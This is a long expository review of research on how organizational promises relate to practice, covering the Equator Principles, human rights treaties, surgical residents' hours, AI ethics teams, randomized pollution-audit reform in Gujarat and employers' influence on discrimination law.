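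In later work, Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen started from the philosopher John Austin's observation that people sometimes do things simply by speaking. When a priest pronounces a couple married, they are married. The furniture company's announcement is different, because the forest is no better off until somebody buys other wood. The three thought that other scholars, in their enthusiasm for treating talk as action, had neglected what has to happen between an announcement and its result.

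Their paper *Talk action dynamics* distinguishes four kinds of aspirational talk by how each relates to action. The examples in the table are about the furniture company.

| Kind of talk | Example | Relation to action | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Staff hold a brainstorm on using less wood. | Nobody expects action yet, and the talk succeeds if it produces more ideas. | People grow impatient or don't want to take part. |
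| Formulation | Top managers say the company will be "a friend of the forest". | The talk sketches a direction, vaguely enough for people who disagree to support it. | Audiences become cynical, or read more into the words than the managers intended. |
| Implementation | The company publishes a plan to stop buying wood from ancient forests within five years. | Outsiders expect action and press for it. | Nobody pays attention, or people have heard too many such plans. |
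| Evaluation | The company explains why it missed its target. | The talk excuses or justifies what the company did or failed to do. | People no longer believe the explanation. |

An organization can move back and forth between these kinds of talk. Vagueness helps managers win support at first, but it can later prevent action because nobody can say what would count as keeping the promise. Vagueness doesn't always protect the company, either. The oil company BP's slogan "Beyond Petroleum" promised nothing definite, yet according to the paper it inspired many spoofs and increased the pressure on BP to phase out fossil fuels, though that pressure did not necessarily reduce its oil production.

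The paper also warns of "aspirational inflation". If every furniture company promises to save the forests, and then to save them sooner, people may stop expecting any of these promises to matter.

*Talk action dynamics* is theoretical and contains no new data. Lisa Koep's interviews with people who work on social responsibility in Britain, Ireland and the United States offer some support for its argument. One executive called public statements a "commitment device", according to *Tweet this*, Emerald Publishing's summary of her research. But people who help write such statements have an obvious reason to think them useful.

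### The banks that signed the Equator Principles

The Equator Principles are voluntary rules for how banks should assess and manage the social and environmental risks of projects they finance, such as dams, mines and power plants. In this kind of lending, called project finance, a bank gets its money back almost entirely from what the finished project earns, so a protest that stops the project can cost the bank its loan. In the early 2000s, campaigners targeted four banks, ABN AMRO, Barclays, Citigroup and WestLB, over projects they considered harmful. These four and six other institutions launched the principles in June 2003.

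Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012), in *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment*, studied what happened next. Seventy institutions had adopted the principles by September 2011, and from 2006 about 80 percent of cross-border project finance, by volume, officially followed them. A campaigner told the researchers that a bank could join just by issuing a press release. People in the industry also described ways around the rules, such as inventing new risk categories to keep a project out of the strictest one, or relabeling project finance as ordinary corporate lending.

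The researchers interviewed 34 people, including bankers, campaigners, consultants and journalists, and spoke to eight of them twice. They also collected more than 750 public documents from 2003 to 2010. They looked for stories that people kept telling about the principles, and found three main ones.

Banks told a success story, in which the principles had spread quickly, made financial sense, and now needed to reach the banks that hadn't joined. Campaigners told a story of failure, saying that banks had signed because signing was easy, had changed little, and should now do what they had promised. Banks also told a third story, which the researchers called the commitment narrative, about carrying out the principles. They described new policies and reports, and said they intended to train staff, improve procedures and perhaps apply the principles to other kinds of lending.

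The campaigners' criticisms appeared early and became less common after 2006, while the banks' talk of commitment was more common from 2007 to 2010. The article says in places that the commitment narrative replaced the other two, but its results show that banks told the success story throughout.

Haack and colleagues used the term "moral entrapment" for what they thought had happened to the banks. By repeating their critics' demands for proper implementation, the banks publicly accepted the critics' standard and indirectly admitted that they had fallen short of it, which made it awkward not to improve. The researchers expected "creeping commitment" to follow, a slow and delayed movement toward keeping the promise. A bank compliance employee gave them the example of bankers who had once told campaigners that greater transparency was impossible, but decided years later that they could provide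 it and might even gain from it.

Haack and colleagues acknowledged that they had no direct evidence that any individual bank had changed its lending, and that they couldn't tell whether the criticism had caused the banks to talk differently. A bank's promise of better implementation doesn't show that its implementation has improved. One campaigner said that after some years of resistance the banks would offer a "very much watered down" version of what campaigners had asked for, such as a working group.

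Some of the better evidence comes from banks that refused to sign. Their representatives repeatedly told the researchers that the principles "may get out of control". A bank that thought the principles were empty would have had little reason to fear them, although this worry may also have been a respectable excuse for not bothering.

Campaigners were not convinced that the commitment was real. While the banks were drafting a third version of the principles, BankTrack, the monitoring network that campaigners founded in 2004, accused them of still financing tar sands, coal-fired power plants and Arctic drilling. The accusation came from a critic, and a project could satisfy rules on assessing and managing risk while still being bad for the climate. But it suggests that years of gradual change had not brought the banks as far as their critics wanted.

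Haack and colleagues concluded from the case that it may be better to let organizations join a standard easily and tolerate some decoupling at first. Strict entry requirements might have limited the principles to a small group of banks, and then signing would never have become normal. This argument depends on the evidence that the banks later changed. Responsible Care was also easy to join, but King and Lenox found no sign that it made its members clean up faster in its early years.

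### Do human rights treaties improve human rights?

Governments have made many promises about human rights. Six core United Nations treaties cover racial discrimination, economic and social rights, civil and political rights, women's rights, torture, and the rights of children. By 2001, 124 states had joined the treaty against torture and 191 had joined the one on children. Each treaty has a committee that collects information about what governments do, but it can't punish governments for breaking their promises or reward them for keeping them.

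Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, tested whether these promises made a difference. They used data on 153 states from 1976 to 1999 and looked at the most basic abuses, such as murder, torture, disappearances and long detention without charge. Their statistical model predicted how repressive a government was in a given year mainly from how many treaties it had ratified and how many memberships the country had in international nongovernmental organizations, which they used to measure its links to campaigners abroad. They also controlled for the government's past repression and the country's wealth, trade, democracy and population. Otherwise, they might have attributed a poor dictatorship's repression to its treaties.

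Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) found that ratifying human rights treaties did not improve a government's behavior and was sometimes associated with worse repression, while closer links to international civil society were associated with less repression. They called this combination the "paradox of empty promises".

Guatemala, for example, ratified its first global human rights treaty in 1982 and had ratified all six by 1992, but abuses reached an extreme level in 1994 and 1995. Nobody knows whether Guatemala would have behaved better without the treaties.

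Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui suggested two explanations for why repression might get worse after a government ratifies a treaty. The government could use the treaty as a shield, because ratification made it look respectable and made it harder for others to demand more. Or the government might have become more repressive anyway, and the treaty could not stop it. The shield would be an example of what Brunsson called compensation, where a promise reduces the pressure to act.

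The researchers credited activists with the good news. As more governments ratified treaties, it became harder for any government to dismiss complaints about torture as interference in its domestic affairs. Groups such as Amnesty International could publicize abuses and embarrass those responsible. In their account, this pressure worked whether or not a government had ratified anything. So the study doesn't quite show that empty promises bind those who make them, because a government that had promised nothing might be held back by a norm that other governments' insincere promises had helped create.

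The finding about civil society has another possible explanation. A government that lets its citizens join foreign organizations may already be less inclined to torture them. Controlling for democracy and past repression makes this explanation less likely to account for the whole result, but can't rule it out.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui cite a case in which governments were more clearly constrained by their own promises. In 1975, the socialist states of Eastern Europe signed the Helsinki Final Act, which included commitments on human rights. Daniel Thomas argued in 2001 that such commitments tend to be empty when made, but that activists could use them to pressure the governments that had signed.

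Ratifying a human rights treaty may also do more good where activists have room to work. Eric Neumayer found in 2005 that ratification often improved respect for human rights, mainly in countries with democratically accountable governments or a strong civil society, which are not the countries where people most need protection.

### What if the monitors became stricter?

Researchers usually score repression by reading annual reports from monitors such as Amnesty International and the US State Department. In 2014, the political scientist Christopher Fariss argued that these scores had become misleading because monitors had raised their standards. Over the years they looked harder and in more places, and counted more kinds of acts as abuse.

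Suppose a country's police killed prisoners in 1980 and had stopped by 2000, though they still beat them. If the earlier report mentioned only the killings and the later one described the beatings in detail, the country might get the same bad score both times. A researcher who compared the scores would conclude that nothing had improved.

This matters for the treaties because governments were ratifying more of them during the same years. A government that ratified a treaty in 1990 would be judged more strictly afterwards than before, so the treaty would look useless or harmful even if it did some good.

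Fariss built a statistical model that allowed the monitors' standard to change over time. It combined their reports with records of specific events, such as mass killings, which are less likely to depend on how strict the monitors were in a given year. In the corrected estimates, respect for human rights improved over the period instead of standing still. Governments that had ratified the treaty against torture also treated people better than those that hadn't, the opposite of what some earlier research had found.

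The correction depends on the event records being more consistent than the reports, which seems reasonable because a massacre is harder to redefine than mistreatment. Fariss's result weakens the evidence that empty promises made treatment worse, but it does not show that the treaty caused the better treatment, because a government that already plans to stop torturing people has little to lose by ratifying.

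Stricter monitoring probably weakens the finding about civil society less. If countries were also forming more links to international organizations during these years, it would have made those links look less helpful than they were.

### Does a promise replace action or lead to it?

Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2020), in *Timely Hypocrisy*, replied to Brunsson's claim about compensation. They accepted that a promise can replace action, but thought Brunsson paid too little attention to time, since a promise that calms people this year may give them something to complain about in five years.

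They also gave an example that supports Brunsson. Chocolate makers including Hershey, Mars and Nestlé had expressed support for ending child slavery, but films and studies showed that cheap cocoa production in West Africa still depended on child labor.

Another of their examples could support either side. Nike ran a campaign about equality in sports with the slogan "Equality should have no boundaries", and critics used the slogan to accuse the company of paying its own workers unequally. At first, Nike gave large grants to promote equality in communities, which helped people other than those workers, and its chief executive promised only to review pay. Christensen and colleagues called such responses "displaced action".

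Their theory is hard to disprove because it appeals to time. If a company hasn't kept its promise after ten years, a supporter can always say that the commitment is still creeping. Brunsson's claim is also hard to disprove, because a supporter can say that any promise that led to action merely failed to satisfy people. To compare the two, someone would have to say in advance how long a company should take to keep a particular promise.

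Both accounts could be right about different promises. The research and arguments so far suggest that a promise is more likely to lead to action when:

- the organization makes it in public, through someone with the authority to speak for it
- critics keep paying attention after the announcement and can find out what the organization does
- the wording is definite enough for people to agree on whether the organization has kept its word
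- someone inside the organization has the job of carrying it out, or a court or regulator can enforce it

A promise is more likely to replace action when:

- critics treat the announcement as a victory and turn to something else
- outsiders know only what the organization says about itself
- there is no deadline, or the organization can keep moving it
- making the promise gives the organization a good name that it can use against further demands

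Few of these conditions have much statistical support. The treaty study supports the idea that outside attention matters, and Westphal and Zajac's work on unused incentive plans supports the idea that a promise can win goodwill. Most of the other conditions are based on case studies and reasoning.

The case studies tend to be success stories. Sharon Livesey and Julie Graham found that the oil company Shell's idealized talk about sustainable development drew it into discussions with critics and eventually changed some of its actions. In another study, managers at the drug company Novo Nordisk used the language of social responsibility to change how their colleagues understood the business. *Talk action dynamics* warns against treating the Shell study as representative. Researchers who want to know how talk leads to action naturally choose companies where it seems to have done so, and they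 rarely study promises that everyone forgot.

The Equator Principles were an unusually favorable case. A few large banks dominated project finance and often lent to the same projects, so they could easily watch each other. Campaigners had organized a permanent network to monitor the banks, and the dams and mines they financed were too big to hide. A company that promises to treat its suppliers fairly may operate under none of these conditions.

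A fairer test would include the promises that nobody remembered. The studies of Responsible Care and the human rights treaties come closer than the case studies because they include the members that did nothing. Their results are much less encouraging than the Shell case.

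## Who inside an organization turns a paper policy into practice?

Critics can demand that an organization follow its own policies, but someone inside has to change how the work gets done. Researchers who spent long periods inside organizations have seen newly hired specialists, a determined boss, and junior staff with a few senior allies do this. Others in similar positions tried and failed, or had an effect other than the advertised one.

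### Hired to keep up appearances

*From Ritual to Reality* (2010) is András Tilcsik's field study of a government agency in a post-communist country. Under outside pressure, the agency had adopted a new budgeting procedure that its established officials did not believe in. At first, staff prepared the required documents, but the officials divided up the money much as before.

The old officials wanted only the appearance of modern budgeting, but even that required people who could produce proper budget documents, so the agency hired some. The newcomers had different training and tended to think that the procedure was the right way to allocate money. As they became more numerous and influential, the agency began to use the procedure for real decisions.

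This is one way a commitment could "creep", as Haack and colleagues thought it had at the Equator banks. If a company wants an impressive environmental report, the people best at writing it may care about the environment. But the company can avoid having such people on staff by paying a consultant to write the report. Newcomers also have to stay long enough to be promoted, and we can't tell from one agency how often they do.

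### A principal who enforced the rules

A new boss can put a policy into practice faster than a growing group of specialists can. Tim Hallett spent two years observing an urban elementary school for *The Myth Incarnate* (2010). The school was officially committed to accountability, but its teachers were used to running their classrooms as they liked, roughly as Meyer and Rowan had described American schools in 1977. Then a new principal arrived who monitored teachers and expected their classroom practice to match the policy.

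Teachers called the result "turmoil". They had built their working habits around the old gap between policy and practice, so they no longer knew what to expect from the principal or what counted as doing their job well. Some came to remember the earlier arrangement as a good one that she had destroyed, and they organized against her.

Inspection damaged morale at the school, as Meyer and Rowan had predicted. The principal may still have been right to inspect, since the teachers had an obvious interest in being left alone and a calmer school doesn't necessarily teach its pupils more. But the case shows why a manager who believes in a policy and has full authority to enforce it might prefer not to.

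### One rule, two hospitals

Surgeons in training, called residents, used to work 100 to 120 hours a week in American hospitals. In 2002, campaigners for patient safety and residents' rights persuaded the council that accredits training programs to limit them to 80 hours, starting in July 2003. *Operating Room* (Kellogg 2009) compared how two teaching hospitals, given the pseudonyms Advent and Bayshore, prepared for the limit.

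She observed both hospitals for 15 months, beginning three months before they introduced new programs in July 2002. For the first eight months, she spent at least 20 hours a week at each. The hospitals were in the same region, had about 40 residents each on their general surgery services, and organized the work the same way.

Top managers at both hospitals found money and staff for the change. They created a night team of three residents so that the others would spend one night a month on call instead of two nights a week. This was easy because residents had often swapped nights before.

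The harder part concerned interns, the first-year residents. They usually worked from four in the morning to nine at night and spent much of that time on paperwork and collecting patient data. The new plan had them leave at about seven in the evening and hand unfinished routine work to the night team, which included residents senior to them. But surgeons had always expected interns to finish this work themselves, and junior surgeons did not ask senior ones for help with chores.

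| Interns' usual working week | Advent | Bayshore |
|---|---|---|
| Before the night teams | About 120 hours | About 120 hours |
| After the night teams started | About 100 hours | About 100 hours |
| At the end of the study | About 80 hours | About 100 hours |

(Kellogg took Advent's final figure from interviews and considered it somewhat idealized, since people went over it in some weeks.)

More senior residents at both hospitals were down to about 80 hours a week as soon as the night teams started. So the policy worked immediately where it helped people with some rank, but not where it required them to do an intern's chores.

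Many staff surgeons opposed the handoffs, which would not shorten their own hours and might give them more people to deal with. Some senior residents opposed them too, because routine work was beneath their status. Surgeons also believed that one resident should follow a patient from admission to discharge, and that more hours in the hospital meant more learning. Kellogg told MIT News that many trainees did not want shorter hours either, even though they "often fell asleep" while she was observing them.

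Each hospital also had people who wanted the change. The directors of the surgery departments worried about losing accreditation and hoped shorter hours would attract better candidates, but they had little say over what staff surgeons did each day. An intern who tried to hand over her paperwork at six o'clock was therefore following official policy, but quite possibly everyone else in the room opposed her.

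Kellogg's explanation for the different outcomes is that reformers at Advent had what she called relational spaces. The idea comes from research on social movements, which had noticed the importance of places where people could talk away from those they opposed, such as black churches during the civil rights movement. A relational space has three features:

- Isolation. Defenders of the old practice are not there to watch.
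- Interaction. People can talk to each other in a way that their daily work doesn't allow.
- Inclusion. The group contains reformers from every position that has to change.

Kellogg added the last of these. Interns who complain to each other in a locker room may agree that the old system is unfair, but no one there can take over the paperwork. An intern who regularly meets with a senior resident, the chief resident and a sympathetic surgeon can agree with them that the intern will hand over the work, the senior resident will take it, and the other two will back them when somebody objects. According to Kellogg, reformers in such spaces became confident that the new division of work was possible, developed arguments for it, and worked out how people of different ranks should treat each other.

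She considered other explanations. Bayshore was smaller, but it put similar resources into its program. It also had a larger share of women among its residents (39 percent against 26), and women were generally more open to the change, so the change should have been easier there. Advent's program had higher status, but if status had made people open to change, she would have expected them to attempt it throughout the hospital, not only in particular spaces.

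The design is better than most in this field because Kellogg studied a failure along with the success. Earlier researchers had credited "free spaces" for the success of movements without checking whether failed movements had lacked them. But two hospitals differ in many ways that no researcher will notice. For the last seven months, Kellogg also spent only about five hours a week at Bayshore, where the practice seemed settled. Her observation ended just as the 80-hour limit came into force, so Bayshore could have changed afterward.

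Other hospitals did not do much better once the limit applied. Kellogg cites a study of its first year in which interns met the limit in only 33 percent of general surgery programs. Her later paper, *Status-Based Countertactics to Block Social Movement Implementation and Microinstitutional Change* (Kellogg 2012), complicates her explanation by comparing Advent with a third hospital, Calhoun. Reformers at Calhoun did organize, but the change still faltered, which she attributed to opponents who used status against the reform. At the hospitals she studied, supporters of long hours sometimes dismissed reform as "feminine". Meeting in private may have been necessary at Advent, but it isn't enough if opponents can make supporters of the reform look like lesser surgeons.

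### Closing gaps a little at a time

Few policies need as clear a confrontation as the one over the interns' paperwork. In *Governing the Gap* (2011), Ruthanne Huising and Susan Silbey studied people who managed environmental, health and safety rules in a research university's laboratories. Scientists there had considerable independence, and general rules about chemicals or waste do not suit every experiment.

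The safety staff who did this well assumed that practice would never match the rules exactly, and tried to keep the gap within acceptable limits. Huising and Silbey called this relational regulation. These staff talked openly about the gap, asked questions that went beyond their own jobs, combined different people's accounts of a problem, and looked for a workable arrangement.

Suppose a chemist keeps bottles of solvent under her bench because the approved cabinet is at the other end of the corridor. A safety officer could write her up every month. Or he could ask why the bottles are there, learn that three other laboratories have the same problem, and persuade the department to buy a second cabinet. The next inspection would then find fewer bottles on the floor, without anyone having to win an argument about the rule.

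This flexibility is risky because an officer who depends on scientists' goodwill may settle for too little, and an outsider who sees a bottle on the floor can't tell a temporary compromise from neglect. Meyer and Rowan's school principal protected her staff by avoiding and overlooking what they did. The safety officers also tolerated gaps between policy and practice, but they had to know about those gaps to do so.

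### What if the expert wants something else?

All of these agents wanted roughly what the policy said. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), by Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin, examines a case where the agent did not. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, many large American banks appointed a chief risk officer, which signaled to regulators and investors that they took risk seriously. The study found that banks that made this appointment then took on more new and risky derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as interest rates or the chance that a borrower defaults.

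They explained this partly by how risk officers saw their job, which was to get the best return for the risk a bank was willing to bear, rather than to minimize risk. The officers' expertise could justify complicated instruments that a more old-fashioned banker would have avoided. The appointment may also have made traders and managers feel less need to restrain themselves, because somebody else was now officially in charge of risk.

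The comparison is observational, and a bank that planned to take more risk would have had a good reason to hire a risk officer first. Still, the result suggests that a senior appointment is not always a step in the right direction. In the study of diversity programs that Dobbin also worked on with Kalev, employers that gave someone responsibility for diversity did somewhat better. One likely reason for the difference is that diversity staff were trying to increase diversity, while risk officers were trying to increase returns.

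### Ethics staff in technology companies

During the 2010s, technology companies facing public distrust published principles for ethical AI and hired people to put them into effect. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) studied what happened to these people. They interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible-AI programs, which deal with issues such as bias, privacy and transparency. They also observed about 40 hours of the field's talks, conferences and webinars in 2022.

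Ethics staff could seldom require their colleagues to do anything. Hardly any interviewees said that colleagues were against ethics, and engineers and product managers were mostly agreeable and said they were happy to help. But when an ethical problem stood in the way of a launch, one former employee said, sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team." The staff wanted reviews early in development, time and money for work such as relabeling data, and the authority to insist on changes before a product came out.

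Ali and colleagues described three main obstacles. The first was the launch schedule. Product managers decided whether a team had time for anything besides the product. Teams often came to the ethics staff only after a model was trained, when a serious objection would mean missing the deadline. Ethics staff who got involved at the design stage had better experiences, since nobody had yet built what they wanted to change.

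The second was measurement. Companies judged teams by figures such as revenue or monthly users, but had no agreed figure for fairness. Engineers who were shown a tool for testing a model on different demographic groups would ask what score they had to reach, and there was often no answer. The burden of proof also fell on the people who wanted caution. One intern at a company that made its money from users' engagement had to find evidence that it would lose more by not slowing its platform down than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there, and without it the company went on favoring engagement.

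Frequent reorganization was the third obstacle. Staff without authority had to rely on personal relationships, which the company kept disrupting. The same intern had three bosses in three months. He couldn't find out what people had tried before, so he risked repeating it.

Ali and colleagues called these workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to win support for each change as if they were selling it. One made sure he knew who had the most influence on a team before he presented his results. Another rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and told teams that she was there to help them make a better product. These methods sometimes worked. But the workers spent more time with teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on the rest, so the least willing teams may well have had the least scrutiny.

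This way of working also put the risk on individuals. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to spot a problem close to a launch and have to become a whistleblower without any protection. Several people thought the risk was greater for colleagues from marginalized groups, who often cared most about the work because they had experienced discrimination. They mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google had made headlines.

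A small minority worked at companies with firmer rules, which required an assessment at the start of development and committee approval for any product the assessment marked as sensitive. They mostly liked this arrangement. Many of the others pointed to privacy and security, where checks were already routine.

The evidence comes mainly from ethics staff, who may be inclined to blame product teams for their own failures. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused to take part because of nondisclosure agreements or legal advice. The interviews may therefore underrepresent the worst experiences, or overrepresent them if the people who had them were the most eager to talk. A director outside the ethics teams told the researchers that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team and that fairness issues rarely came up, although academics had repeatedly criticized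 his part of the company for racially biased algorithms. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at work. Six people are too few to tell us much about the industry, but one in six is strikingly low for teams that companies advertise to the public.

The study appeared in June 2023, before AI developers had published their first frontier safety frameworks. The people interviewed mostly dealt with products such as recommendation systems, and few had any formal say over a release. Safety staff whose tests are part of a written release procedure are not necessarily as weak. They may face the same deadlines, but they have a formal role in releases, which the interviewees were asking for.

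### What did the successful agents have?

The cases are too few and too different for a formal comparison, but they help to show which advantages are enough by themselves.

| Setting | Authority over the work | Support from colleagues | Backing from outside | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Little at first, more as the specialists gained influence | A growing number of like-minded newcomers | Pressure to adopt the procedure | The procedure became real |
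| School | The principal's formal power | Many teachers opposed her | The wider demand for accountability | Enforcement, with turmoil |
| Advent | Interns had none | Reformers of several ranks, who could meet in private | The accreditation rule | Interns' hours fell to about 80 |
| Bayshore | Interns had none | Reformers did not organize across ranks | The accreditation rule | Interns' hours stayed at about 100 |
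| Technology companies | Usually none | Personal contacts, which reorganizations disrupted | Few clear legal standards | Some changes, depending on the team |

Outside backing clearly mattered at the hospitals, since surgeons had worked these hours for decades and nobody would have set up night teams without the new rule. But Advent and Bayshore faced the same rule and received similar resources, so neither the rule nor the resources can explain why only one hospital changed. Many of the technology workers hoped that regulation, especially with fines, would make their leaders take them seriously. It might well, and it would also give them a standard to cite when an engineer asks what score is good enough. But Bayshore's experience suggests that they would still need a product manager willing to act on it.

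Allies are more useful if their own jobs are the ones that have to change. An ethics team could double in size and still have nobody who could change a launch date. Greater numbers helped the agency's newcomers because they did the budgeting themselves. At Advent, a few people were enough to start because they included both those who handed over the work and those who received it.

Protected time is easy to overlook because it looks like an ordinary meeting, but it let the reformers at Advent settle who would do what before an opponent challenged them. Ethics staff who first see a product a week before launch have to make their case, find supporters and propose a remedy all at once, in front of the people who would miss their deadline.

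Authority can replace some of these advantages, as the school principal showed, though using it led to conflict. Authority also makes the agent's own aims more important. A chief risk officer has rank, staff and the approval of regulators, but if the bank gives him a bonus for higher returns, he may well find a safe-looking way to take more risk.

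## Do monitoring and law close the gap?

As the interns at Bayshore found, outside enforcement alone isn't enough. Research on factories suggests that enforcement works better when someone regularly checks what a factory does. Research on American employment law suggests that enforcement can also protect policies that exist only on paper, because courts may accept them as evidence of good conduct.

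### Plants that promised to police themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency has a self-audit program that offers lower penalties to companies that look for their own violations, report them and correct them. A plant that uses the program is in effect promising to police itself. It may keep that promise, for example by checking its chimneys every month, or it may accept the lower penalties without changing how it operates.

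Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act to find out which plants kept this promise. Plants were more likely to keep it if regulators heavily monitored both them and their competitors. A manager who expects an inspector every few months has a reason to keep up the monthly checks. Inspecting competitors may help because no rival can then save money by skipping the work.

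Plants that promised to police themselves were more likely to do it if they had not been explicitly threatened with sanctions. Threats put a manager in a different position than surveillance does, which may explain why the findings on the two seem to conflict. If a regulator warns every paint factory in a state to audit itself or face penalties, a manager who signs up the next day may mainly want the regulator to go away.

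Short and Toffel argued that self-policing relies partly on people's sense that they ought to obey the law, which enforcement can support or undermine. A simpler explanation is that plants that volunteer without a threat probably include more that meant to improve anyway, while a threat brings in reluctant ones. If so, the threat may not have damaged anyone's motives.

Plants with a poor record of compliance were significantly less likely to keep their promise to police themselves, so self-policing is least reliable at the plants where regulators most need improvement. Short and Toffel concluded that self-policing can be useful but can't replace traditional enforcement, which relies on deterrence. Their conclusion fits the early record of Responsible Care, a chemical industry program that had no penalties.

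### Reports for the Chinese government

A government can influence companies without giving orders. In the 2000s, the Chinese government signaled that it wanted companies to take social responsibility seriously, and some began to publish reports on it. In *Corporate Social Responsibility Reporting in China*, Marquis and Qian (2014) studied the reports that about 1,600 listed companies issued between 2006 and 2009. They asked what led a company to publish a report, and what led it to back the report with real activity.

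Their answer to the first question was dependence on the government, which they assessed by looking at, for example, who owned a company and whether its executives sat on political councils. Their answer to the second was the risk that officials would check. This risk was higher for companies whose leaders had close ties to the bureaucracy or that were based in regions with more developed government institutions, and these companies' reports tended to have more substance.

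A property developer that needs building permits and whose chairman sits on a political council would have good reason to publish an impressive report about its work for the community. If local officials never visit, it may publish the report without doing the work.

This adds to Oliver's prediction that organizations resist a demand less when they depend on those who make it. The developer depends heavily on the government and does not openly resist, but it gives the government only a document. However, Marquis and Qian could not randomly assign companies to attentive officials. Regions with better institutions may also have richer companies, which can more easily afford to do what their reports describe.

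### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat avoids this problem because it randomly selected which factories got stricter checks. Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures the factory's air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator.

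On paper the system was strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports and close factories that broke the rules. In the year before the experiment, it had the water or power cut off at about 10 percent of the factories in the study.

But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors could win business by being lenient, and a factory that had agreed on the results in advance had no reason to pay for real measurements. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to act on and reviewed them mostly as a formality, which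 makes the old system a good example of auditing as ritual.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample was 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of them and made these changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
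- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. These were the back-checks, and half of them took place within ten days of the audit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

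The changes support each other. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win auditors work, even with occasional back-checks. An auditor with a guaranteed fee and no back-checks could invent the numbers and still be paid.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some factories under the old system without warning the auditors. Auditors under that system reported that 93 percent of factories met the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from a boiler's chimney, but the back-checks found that 59 percent exceeded it. Auditors reported readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself for 73 percent of the factories, while the back-checks found only 19 percent in that range. A reading just under the limit is presumably less likely to attract attention than a suspiciously low one.

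The table covers all the pollutants in the comparison. The figures are approximate, because they are calculated from the study's regression estimates.

| | Auditors' readings within the legal limit | Back-check readings within the legal limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% |
| New system | 67% | 62% |

The gap between what auditors reported and what the back-checks found shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly at factories under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

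### Did the factories pollute less?

About six months after the last audit visits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at factories in both groups. On average, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower under the new system. The reduction was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant.

The size of the reduction depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the average reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They thought the extreme readings were genuine, since those factories had a history of violations and other samples from them were also far above average.

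The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. It was 57 percent at factories under the old system, and the estimated increase of under 3 points could easily be due to chance. The dirtiest factories cut their pollution, though often not down to the limit, and most of the others changed little.

The way the regulator responded to violations probably explains this. When its own inspectors found pollution at less than 1.5 times the limit, fewer than 10 percent of its responses were severe, meaning a warning of closure or an order to cut off the power. That share rose to more than 70 percent when pollution was above ten times the limit. A factory slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report.

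Duflo and colleagues tested the changes only as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. But all the auditors in the new system became eligible at once, so there was no random comparison to test this. The researchers also warned that the effects might fade over time, for example if the people doing the back-checks began to collude with auditors. Under both systems, roughly three in ten factories filed no audit in a given year.

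The researchers estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought each factory about $7,300 in benefits, but they called these numbers far from definitive.

### How employers can shape the law they have to obey

Gujarat's regulator knew that the auditors' reports were unreliable and largely ignored them. According to the sociologist Lauren Edelman, American judges have sometimes trusted an employer's paperwork more than it deserved.

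Edelman set out the first part of her argument in 1992, in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, using a survey of 346 organizations. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination in employment but did not define it, so employers couldn't tell exactly how to comply. Many created special offices and written rules, which employees and officials could see but which left managers largely free to hire and promote as before. Edelman argued that a law invites this kind of response if it is ambiguous, regulates procedures more than results, and is weakly enforced.

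In the second part, she argued that these structures can change what the law means in practice. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, in *When organizations rule*, published in 2011, called this process "legal endogeneity". The law is endogenous in the sense that its meaning comes partly from the organizations it is supposed to regulate. The process works roughly as follows:

1. A vague law leaves employers unsure how to show that they comply.
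2. They create visible structures, such as grievance procedures, formal evaluations and antiharassment policies.
3. Personnel managers and lawyers recommend the same structures to other employers, until every respectable employer seems to need them.
4. An employee sues, and the employer's lawyer presents the structures as evidence of fair treatment. The employee's lawyer may also think of them as normal and not ask whether they work.
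5. The judge accepts them as evidence that the employer did not discriminate.
6. Other employers learn from such rulings that the structures offer protection, which gives them another reason to adopt them.

Judges can give a structure more or less weight. Suppose a hospital clerk says that her manager refused to promote her because of her race, and the hospital points to its grievance procedure. The judge might merely mention the procedure, or might treat it as relevant and ask how it worked in her case. Edelman and colleagues used the term "judicial deference" only when a judge infers from the existence of the procedure that the hospital treated her fairly, without asking whether the procedure was adequate. It might be inadequate if, for example, the manager who refused the promotion also decides grievances.

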